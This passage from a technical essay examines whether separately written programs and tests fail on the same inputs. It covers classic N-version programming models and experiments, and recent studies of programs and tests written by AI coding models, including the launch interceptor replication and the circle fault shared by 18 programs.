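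Mixing methods can do harm, however, if one is much worse than the other. Suppose method B has a difficulty of 0.6 on the hard inputs in the example, twice that of A. The mixed pair then fails together on 0.18% of inputs, compared with 0.09% for two programs by method A. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that the general result does not extend to majority voting, where three programs by three methods can do worse than three by the same method. The choice of a second author therefore depends on which inputs the author fails on as well as how often it fails, and average scores measure only how often.

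### From a second program to a check

A check fails when it lets an error through, and it is more likely to do so for some errors than for others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the covariance model to methods of finding faults in a single program. Their difficulty function runs over faults instead of inputs. For each fault i that a program might contain, let p(i) be the probability that it contains the fault and m(i) the probability that a check misses it. The expected number of undetected faults is then

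p(1)m(1) + p(2)m(2) + p(3)m(3) + …

Dividing this sum by the expected number of faults, p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + …, gives the check's miss rate on this author's faults. The rate is high if the check is most likely to miss the faults that the author is most likely to make.

The same reasoning works for inputs. Let t(x) be the probability that the program is wrong on input x, as before, and m(x) the probability that the check would miss an error there, either because it does not try such an input or because it expects the wrong output. Then

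P(program wrong and check misses it) = E[t]E[m] + Cov(t, m)

Take the same hard and easy inputs, and suppose that the check misses 80% of errors on the hard ones and 10% elsewhere. Its average miss rate over all inputs is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.7%. Multiplying this by the program's failure rate of 0.31% predicts that undetected errors will affect 0.033% of inputs. The actual figure is

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00241

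or 0.24% of inputs, about seven times as many. Of the errors that the program actually makes, the check misses 78%, although a developer who had measured it with errors spread evenly over the inputs would expect 10.7%.

Now suppose another check has the opposite profile, missing 10% of errors on the hard inputs and 80% elsewhere. Its average miss rate in the same measurement would be 79%, but undetected errors would affect only 0.038% of inputs, less than a sixth as many as with the first check. The program makes nearly all of its errors on the hard inputs, so the check's miss rate there matters far more than its average.

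Repeating the first check would not make up for its weakness. Two separate applications would leave errors on 0.19% of inputs, so the second would catch only about a fifth of what the first missed. Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating the same method has diminishing returns in general. An error that survives one application is probably hard for that method to catch, so it is likely to survive the next.

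### Combining two checks on one program

The 2000 study also applied the model to data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test the program's functions. They had planted eight faults in each of two simulated signalling programs. After some exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained. For each method, the share of students who missed a fault estimates how hard that fault was to find.

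Some faults were much harder for one group than for the other. One was missed by 15% of the code checkers but 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the code checkers but 28% of the testers. From such figures, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults would remain after two checks:

| Share of faults missed by | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
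| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, a code checker and a tester together would leave fewer faults than two code checkers or two testers, even though the code checkers did better on average. The covariance was slightly positive in program 1 and negative in program 2, where the combination would do better than independence predicts.

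Eight faults are too few to show whether a covariance is positive or negative. For program 2, the correlation between the two methods' miss rates is about −0.5, which could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. The authors also calculated the figures for two checks by assuming that two people miss a given fault independently. The experiment therefore supports combining the two methods, but it does not test that assumption.

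Such figures are also hard to apply to a new program, because the same fault seldom turns up twice. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using classes of faults instead. Four of the sixteen faults concerned the labels that encode permitted train routes. Code checkers missed these 70% of the time and testers missed them 29% of the time. For the other twelve faults, the rates were 33% and 55%. If developers can estimate how many faults of each class a new program will contain, they can predict how well different checks will work on it.

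The choice of classes affects the answer, because faults within a class also differ in difficulty. For a program in which half of the faults concern route labels, the authors estimate that two testers would miss 19.2% of the faults, slightly fewer than the 19.4% missed by one check of each kind. These estimates ignore differences within each class, and the authors acknowledge that this makes repeated use of one method look better than it is. Including the variation found in the experiment raises the estimate for two testers to about 23% and hardly changes the estimate for the combination.

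### When the checker has seen the code

All of these calculations assume that on any one input, or for any one fault, the two mistakes occur independently. This may be reasonable for a tester who works from the specification alone. If the tester has seen the code, the formula needs another term. Let c(x) be the amount by which the probability that both are wrong on x exceeds t(x)m(x). Then

P(program wrong and check misses it) = E[t]E[m] + Cov(t, m) + E[c]

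In the delivery-fee case, suppose that 30% of programmers misread the €50 boundary and that 30% of testers working separately do the same. Both will be wrong 9% of the time. If the testers instead copy their expected values from the code, they will repeat every mistake, and both will be wrong 30% of the time. The difference, c(50), is 0.21. Hiding the code from the testers removes this difference, but both will still be wrong 9% of the time.

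The same distinction applies to AI models. Two programs that one model writes in separate sessions from the same instructions fit Eckhardt and Lee's version, because they are independent draws from a single population. Programs by two different models fit Littlewood and Miller's version, and the covariance depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both models. It may well be positive, since *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traced many of the failures that coding agents shared to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Code and tests from a single conversation fit neither version, because the model can see the code when it writes the tests.

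### What the models assume about authors

Real projects hire whoever is available rather than drawing authors at random, and those people may have attended the same courses or worked for the same company. The project manager may also answer one team's question by sending a correction to everyone. Eckhardt and Lee assume independence only in how the programs are selected. If that selection is not independent, it adds another source of dependence to the one they describe.

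The results are also averages over all the pairs of programs that a customer might have bought. Two particular programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, and so never fail together, without contradicting the model. The model therefore can't be used to work out how dependent the failures of a particular pair are, and a developer usually has only one pair.

Programs also change after their authors first write them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the earlier models as static because they represent programs at a single moment. Debugging makes each program more reliable, but it may also make the programs more alike. Two teams that debug with the same tests will tend to remove the same faults and leave the same ones behind.

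### Why the difficulty function is hard to measure

Estimating the difficulty of a single input takes many separately written programs. Even if all 27 programs in the launch interceptor experiment were right on some input, its difficulty could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Distinguishing a difficulty of 1% from one of 2% would take hundreds of programs. No ordinary project could pay people to write that many, though AI models now make large samples much cheaper.

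A coarser measurement needs only two programs. Littlewood and colleagues propose dividing the inputs into classes and measuring each program's failure rate in each class. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the products over the classes gives an estimate of how often both programs fail on the same input. This estimate accounts for differences between classes, but it is still likely to be too low because inputs within a class also differ in difficulty.

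In the first numerical example, suppose a developer suspects that unusual inputs are hard and classifies 10% of inputs as unusual, including all the truly hard ones. Each program fails on about 3% of the unusual inputs and 0.01% of the others. The developer would then estimate that both programs fail together on 0.1 × 0.03² + 0.9 × 0.0001², or about 0.009%, of inputs. This is nine times the figure from multiplying the overall failure rates, but the true figure is ten times the estimate. The estimate misses most of the dependence because the unusual class mixes a few very hard inputs with many easy ones.

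### Can an experiment establish independence?

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can measure the reliability of the most critical software, which must have a failure probability of less than about one in ten million per hour. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

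Engineers could avoid such long tests by assuming independence, as in the airliner calculation. Butler and Finelli's objection starts from the formula for the failure of a three-program vote. If P₁₂ is the probability that programs 1 and 2 fail together, and similarly for the other pairs and for all three, then

P(system fails) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

The system fails at least as often as any pair fails together, so if the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must fail together less often than that too. Unless engineers assume the failures are independent, they have to measure these joint failure rates, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

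A long test without joint failures can also be misleading. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in ten million. The chance of seeing any joint failure in 100 years of testing is only about 8%. An engineer who saw none and concluded that the programs fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at about three in ten billion hours, several hundred times too low.

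Experiments on less reliable programs can show that failures are dependent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but if they found independence, engineers would still have to extrapolate that result to programs that fail far less often. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". They apply the same argument to more general models of coincident failure, because a formula that predicts joint failures from measurable quantities would itself need testing on extremely reliable programs.

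Their argument concerns extreme reliability, which most software does not need. The two programs in the first numerical example each fail on 0.31% of inputs. In a test on 10,000 random inputs, they would be expected to fail together about nine times, compared with 0.1 times if their failures were independent. A developer could detect dependence of that size in an afternoon, given a way to recognise a wrong answer when both programs give it.

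## Do programs written by different AI models fail independently?

For a long time, only a few safety-critical systems used N-version programming, because it meant paying several teams to write the same program. AI models can now write dozens of versions of a small program for very little money, so researchers have returned to the question of whether separately written versions fail independently, this time using versions written by AI models.

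An early project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), aimed instead to protect against bugs in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. It used a language model to rewrite 30 functions from real C libraries, and kept only the variants that a formal equivalence checker could prove identical in behaviour to the original. A compiler bug that corrupts one variant may not affect another. But the method can't protect against a misread specification, because every variant behaves exactly like the original.

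### The launch interceptor experiment with coding agents

In 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, and had each model write one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. The agents received the original specification, fifteen sample inputs with outputs, the comparison function and a short instruction that suggested no algorithm.

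As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main trial, and 48 did. Twelve of the other 21 never produced the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs, using the 1986 definition of failure. They compared the outputs with those of a new reference program, which they had written in Python and checked with 82 separate tests.

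More than half of the programs, 27 of the 48, never failed, including all eleven from Codex. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs. The average was 387, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. (The paper gives 24 as the number of 1986 programs that failed at least once, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.)

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. Knight and Leveson's formula predicts 115.36 such inputs if failures are independent, which puts the observed count 29.2 standard deviations too high. The researchers also ran the test separately for each language:

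| Programs | Number | Coincident failures expected | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 3.7 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 17.5 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 85 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 155 |

The ratio is lowest for all 48 programs together, partly because one very bad program inflates the expected count. It failed on about 1% of inputs and the others had 8,128 failures between them, so chance alone would make it coincide with them about 85 times. Without that program, the expected count drops to about 30 while the observed count stays at 429, and the ratio rises to about 14. Group size also lowers the ratio, because each further program with a fault that others already have raises the expected count but adds no new coincident inputs. The low ratio is therefore weak evidence that mixing languages makes failures more independent.

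Shape of Code recalculated the figures for each language from the published data and got slightly different numbers, such as 57 expected and 424 observed for Python. The differences are far too small to make the results consistent with independent failures.

### One mistake in eighteen programs

Nearly all of the coincident failures come from the same 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues measured how closely the failures of each pair of programs overlapped, and 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Together with the published averages, this implies that 18 of the 48 programs fail on those 419 inputs, and that 16 of the 18 fail on no others.

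The fault affects two of the fifteen conditions in the specification, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents' programs calculate the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but they can differ greatly if it has one. For points at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 4, while the circle through all three has a radius of 8.5. A faulty program therefore wrongly finds that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 5.

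All the Rust programs' failures were in these two conditions, and they fail on the same 419 inputs as the others, so this mistake must account for the whole cluster. It causes a failure only when the given radius lies between the two that the program has confused and the wrong value still affects the output. Such failures are rare enough for acceptance testing to miss. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests.

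The circle conditions seem to me hard but not ambiguous, since the specification asks whether the points fit and the programs calculate something else.

A second, much smaller cluster does involve a real ambiguity. Two other conditions concern the angle formed by three points, and the specification doesn't settle which way round to measure it. A program can check that the inner angle is smaller than π − ε, where ε is a number given in the input, or that the outer angle is larger than π + ε. These tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the supplied comparison function ignores differences that are small relative to the numbers compared. Because the outer angle is the larger number, a narrow gap can count as a difference in the first test and as equality in the second. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outer angle, and the reference program used the inner one. The Gemini programs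 are probably the two that fail together on the remaining ten inputs, though whether they are wrong depends on how one reads the specification.

Changing the language or the agent system did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent system failed on identical inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different systems.

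### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues calculated the majority vote for all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a trio. About 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

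The worst trio still failed on 419 inputs, though, and that number gives away what remains. A trio is wrong on all 419 if at least two of its members have the circle fault. With 18 such programs and 30 others, the number of these trios is

(18 × 17 / 2) × 30 + (18 × 17 × 16 / 6) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406

Their contribution to the average is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96 failures. The other 0.03 comes from the 46 trios that contain both programs of the second cluster. The average for single programs divides in the same way:

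| Source of failures | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Circle fault | 157.13 | 130.96 |
| Everything else | 230.31 | 0.03 |
| Total | 387.44 | 130.99 |

The vote removed almost every failure that was unique to one program, and most of those failures came from the worst program. It removed only a sixth of the failures caused by the shared fault. If all the programs had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million.

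In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the 419 inputs have a difficulty of 18/48, or about 0.38. This is below one half, so voting helps on them, and a vote among all 48 programs would be right on every input. But the figure depends on which models the experimenters included. If 25 of the 48 programs had contained the circle fault, the same vote would have been wrong on all 419 inputs.

One well-chosen test would have been more useful than two extra programs. A test with three points in a flat triangle and a radius between those of the two circles exposes the fault in all 18 programs, provided that whoever writes the test works out the right answer.

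The experiment covers one problem, which researchers have used since the 1980s, so the models may well have seen its specification or solutions in training. The experiment has only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so the results can't show whether a model makes the circle mistake every time or only occasionally.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied smaller programs but covered far more problems. They started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that models nearly always solved or nearly always failed, along with those that had very short solutions, which left 224. Twelve models wrote programs for each problem in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, in response to three styles of prompt: a plain request,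 a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model made five attempts at each combination of problem, language and prompt style, for a total of about 200,000 programs.

The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had screened their students' programs. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other. These partly correct programs are the ones that matter here, because a developer might have accepted them.

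To compare two programs, suppose that one fails a of T tests and the other fails b. If the failures of each program fall on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is ab/T. The *overlap score* measures how far the observed number of shared failures, O, lies from this expectation, in standard deviations:

Z = (O − ab/T) / √V, where V = ab(T − a)(T − b) / (T²(T − 1))

For example, if one program fails three of ten tests and another fails two, they would share 0.6 failures on average by chance. The score is 2.3 if both of the second program's failures are among the first program's three, and −1 if they share none. The formula accounts for how often each program fails, so two bad programs don't get a high score merely for failing often.

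On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average rose to 3.39 and the share of significant pairs to 72%. Part of the rise in the average comes from the formula, which gives a higher score for the same degree of overlap when there are more tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests out of T get a score of √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for twenty. The averages are roughly 0.7 and 0.8 of these maximums.

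Pairs of programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs by different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Language made a smaller difference. Prompt style made almost none, so asking a model for an unconventional solution evidently doesn't stop it from making its usual mistakes.

### How much of the possible gain does voting deliver?

Nogueira and colleagues also let groups of three or five programs vote. They counted a group as reliable on a problem only if its majority passed every test. Since good programs leave a vote little to improve, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that voting delivers, which they call *redundancy effectiveness*:

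(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

If three programs each fail one of ten tests, none is fully correct, so their average reliability is 0. If their failures were independent, a majority vote would pass any one test with probability 0.972 and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75, which is the possible gain from voting. The actual gain is 1 if the three programs fail on different tests, because the vote then passes all ten, and 0 if two or more fail on the same test. The researchers add up the actual and possible gains over many groups and divide the actual total by the possible total.

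| Members of the group | Reliability, three programs | Effectiveness, three programs | Reliability, five programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
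| Different prompt styles | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.44 |

A single program had an average reliability of 0.88, so using five programs raised reliability by only 0.03. The 0.88 figure is hard to reconcile with the overall counts, in which about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Averaging over problems and treating edge cases separately may explain the difference.

In the table, groups of programs from a single model are more reliable than mixed groups (0.92 against 0.90 for three programs), yet they gain much less from voting. The screening explains this, because it makes the single-model average mostly an average over strong models. A strong model has more programs left after the basic tests, and the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of programs. Suppose that on some problem a strong model has ten programs left and a weak one has four. The strong model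 then supplies 71% of the programs but 120 of the 124 single-model trios, and all of the single-model groups of five. A strong model's programs are already good individually, and they gain little from a vote because they tend to fail on the same tests.

All twelve models achieved a larger share of the possible gain when their programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of their own. The best-matched pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an overlap score of only 0.80, and groups of five programs drawn from these two models achieved 69% of the possible gain. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs made results worse.

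But the most reliable mixture, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A developer who knows which model is best for a task may do better using only that model. Identifying the best model requires test problems with known answers, which voting does not require.

### Are the models alike, or are some tests just hard?

The overlap score assumes that every test is equally likely to catch a faulty program. But in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty between tests are enough to make programs fail on the same ones. Nogueira and colleagues treat edge cases separately for this reason, but difficulty also varies within each group of tests.

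The effect could be large enough to explain the whole result. Suppose a problem has ten tests, and 90% of programs fail each of the two hard ones while 5% fail each of the other eight. Two programs drawn independently from this population would share about 1.6 failures on average, compared with the score's baseline of about 0.5. Their average score would be about 2, which is what the study found.

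For someone deciding whether to rely on a vote, it doesn't matter whether programs fail together because a test is hard or because the models share a tendency, since the vote is wrong either way. Uneven difficulty makes the score too high only as a measure of how alike the models are. The higher scores within a single model are better evidence of similarity, because all the models faced the same tests.

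The study's data could further separate the two explanations. With up to 900 programs per problem, one could estimate how often each model's programs fail a given test, multiply the rates for two models, and compare the product with how often their programs actually fail that test together.

Nogueira and colleagues instead looked for common causes by hand, reading about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen problems, mostly problems with very high or very low overlap. Where overlap was high, the shared fault was usually obvious. On one problem, many programs used a loop where a single calculation would have been enough, and they ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

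Programs that failed different tests sometimes made the same mistake. For a problem about how equal values connect on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of them had the same root cause, which was relying on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignoring where the values lay. This label is broad, however, and another reader might have counted several faults where the researchers counted one. A vote among the programs could still benefit from the different patterns, because its result depends on which tests each program fails and not on why.

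The programs were short, the problems had been public since 2021, and the twelve models were small or dated by 2026. The researchers argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because their specifications are clear. That is plausible for failures caused by misread requirements. But the researchers chose problems that models often get wrong, so their reliability figures don't apply to everyday programming.

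### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Models also share wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

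Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for code, then as models improve, their programs would have fewer faults, but checks by other models would be less independent.

Shared errors can also have less worrying explanations. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would choose them too. The answer key may also be wrong. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and that two excellent models each appear to miss 80. Half of their apparent errors may then be correct answers, on which they naturally agree. For weak models that miss 400, those 40 questions make up at most a tenth of the apparent errors. Models may also favor certain answer positions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question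 Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, beyond overall skill, the strongest common pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for particular answer letters, though it came mainly from one small model.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether two models share wrong answers more than the general appeal of those answers would explain. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared wrong answers exceeded this baseline by 0.17 for models that write most alike and by 0.09 for those that write least alike. They measured similarity by how well a compression program shortened two models' answers to unrelated questions when it processed them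 together. The baseline does not account for some questions being harder overall, so difficulty may explain part of the excess.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides the newest evidence that strong models tend to err on the same questions. When models were asked to pick the better of two answers, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question barely changed the correlation among the strong models. This control is useful but incomplete, because a question can be hard for strong models in ways that the small models' errors don't reveal.

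Two studies found the opposite pattern. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' answers strayed from a standard on 62 tasks. It reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, from Anthropic and Google, and about 0.90 among the weaker ones. In Nogueira and colleagues' contest programs, too, the stronger models had less in common with the others, apparently because they avoided the simple mistakes that weak models share. The question remains open for code, because the studies differ in what they count as an error and the contest programs include none by the strongest models of 2026.

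### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how well a larger group will do. Suppose three programs each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. This can happen if exactly two programs fail on three-quarters of inputs and none fails on the rest, or if all three fail on one-quarter of inputs and exactly one fails on the rest. A majority vote is wrong 75% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second.

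*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counts how often all models are wrong on the same problem, because no vote among their answers can then be right. All 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%). On hard programming problems, all 18 models failed the same five of 63 (7.9%), although with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

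Question format greatly affected how often all the models failed together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always chose the right option. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on the same ten questions. With enough models, one will probably guess the right option by chance, but a model is very unlikely to produce a working program by guessing. Multiple-choice studies may therefore understate how often all models fail together on code.

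A majority of models can also be wrong when another model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) describes the same problem in programming as a "popularity trap", in which several models converge on the same incorrect solution and picking the most common answer selects it.

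## Do AI-written tests miss the faults in AI-written code?

Developers usually ask an AI model for one program and a set of tests, rather than three programs and a vote on their outputs. Those tests can miss a fault either because no input triggers it or because the expected value is wrong.

Hiding the program from the model that writes the tests keeps it from copying the program's wrong answers. The model can still misread the description or overlook the input that would expose a fault.

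### Tests written with and without the code

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much hiding the code helps. They took programming tasks from the public collections HumanEval+ (164 short Python problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that often need external libraries). Each task comes with a description, a correct program and a set of tests. Five models (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta) wrote ten programs for each task. The researchers kept the programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one of the task's tests.

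They then selected programs whose faults were hard to find. They discarded every program that failed more than half of its task's tests, then kept only the program that failed the fewest tests for each task. If one delivery-fee function charged everybody €5 and another went wrong only at €50, they would have kept the second.

In some conditions, the models wrote tests for these programs in a fresh session, given the task description, the faulty program or both. In another, the researchers asked for tests later in the conversation in which they had asked the model for the program. They inserted the chosen faulty program into that conversation as the model's own answer, to keep the faults the same in every condition.

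Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written later in the conversation detected about 14%. Tests written in a fresh session from both the description and the program did no better than those from the conversation. Their detection rate was 13.2 percentage points below the description-only rate, and when the model had only the program, the rate was 15.1 points below it. Adding the description to the faulty program therefore made almost no difference, and the 1.9-point gap was not statistically significant for any model.

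Three common prompting techniques did not solve the problem. In the first, *chain-of-thought*, the model reasons about the expected behaviour step by step before it writes any tests. In *chain-of-verification*, it writes tests, answers questions designed to reveal mistakes in them, and then corrects them. The third technique has the model summarise the program in words first. The table shows how many percentage points each condition fell short of the description alone:

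| Model | Description and code | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Summary of the code | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 7.9 |

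A summary might not help. For example, "Orders above €50 ship free" accurately summarizes the faulty delivery-fee function, but a test based on it would be just as wrong as one based on the code.

The number of tests doesn't explain why the models detected more faults from the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and only 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the gap either, because it was between about 95% and 99% in every condition except when the model had only the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was at least moderately correlated with the ability to detect bugs when models wrote tests from correct code, but only weakly correlated when they wrote tests from faulty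 code. A developer who doesn't yet know whether the code is correct therefore can't infer much from high coverage.

Even a weak description can be more useful than the code for writing tests. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three deliberately weakened versions of each description. Tests written from these still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more of the faults than tests written with the code in view. But MBPP's problems are simple and widely known, so a model may be able to guess what a vague description means, which it could not do for a company's own pricing rules.

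The larger problem is that tests written without the code still missed about three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead picked a faulty program at random for each of 470 tasks. Eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, wrote the tests. On average across three collections of tasks, the tests detected 69% of the faulty programs when the model had only the description, 63% when it also had the faulty program, and 42% when it had only the faulty program.

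Adding the code to the description lowered scores by 6 points in the older study and 13 in the newer one. A program that is wrong only on rare inputs may mislead a tester more than one that is obviously wrong, but neither study tested this. Faults that are hard to find matter more to developers, because they usually notice the obvious ones in the first few runs.

### Wrong inputs or wrong expected values?

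Seeing the code seems to help a model choose test inputs but make its expected values less reliable. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written from the description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. A tester that reads the line `if total > 50` is more likely to try a €50 order, but also more likely to expect the answer that the function gives. The researchers conclude that assertion quality probably explains the difference in detection, though they did not measure it directly.

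A developer might therefore take inputs from a tester that has seen the code and expected values from one that has not. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) suggests that the gain would be limited. In its study of faults in programs by five models, the generated tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, even when the model writing the tests had inputs that trigger the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour. The description improved detection, but a person still had to check the expected values.

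Earlier studies also found that wrong expected values are the most common error in AI-written tests. Huang and colleagues sorted GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval by cause. When the model worked from the description alone, 99.3% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected value and 0.7% had an invalid input. Adding faulty code to the description hardly changed this. With only the faulty code, nearly half of the incorrect tests had invalid inputs, presumably because the prompt no longer described what kind of input the program was for. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, found that failed assertions made up 64% of the errors in tests by three models.

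These counts include only incorrect tests. A test suite can also miss the fault because it never tries a €50 order, even if all its tests are correct. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions. They had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, write tests for 895 complex Java functions from public repositories, using four prompting methods. Of the resulting 14,320 test suites, 10,329 ran successfully and contained something to evaluate.

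The researchers first checked whether the tests tried the unusual values that each input's type allows. If an input could be true or false, the tests tried each value more than 93% of the time. But if an input could be null (Java's marker for a missing object), they tried null only 34.8% of the time. The figures were 38.8% for empty text or lists and 23.8% for negative numbers. In the delivery fee example, such tests would try €30 and €80 but never a negative total, which a refund might produce.

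The researchers then changed one piece of a function at a time to see whether the tests would fail. The tests failed for only 10% of changes to code that runs after an error, and 31% of changes to code that handles values that no other case covers. When the researchers changed a returned value that the tests reached, the tests failed 84% of the time on average. The lowest rate for returned values came from replacing an object's contents with default values. The tests failed for only a third of these changes, often because they checked only that the function had returned an object.

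Feedback can reduce these omissions. When GPT-5.4 received a list of artificial faults that its tests had missed and could revise the tests once, it tried null 69% of the time, compared with 33% after a plain request. Two of the models also rarely tried negative numbers and empty values on 700 simpler functions, so the functions' complexity does not fully explain the gaps. Some omissions may be harmless, because the researchers inferred from an input's type that null was worth testing, and a function's specification may rule null out.

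Shi and colleagues say that tests written by people show the same bias towards normal inputs and expected behaviour. They base this on earlier research and did not compare the models with human testers themselves. If they are right, replacing the AI tester with a person won't necessarily fill these gaps.

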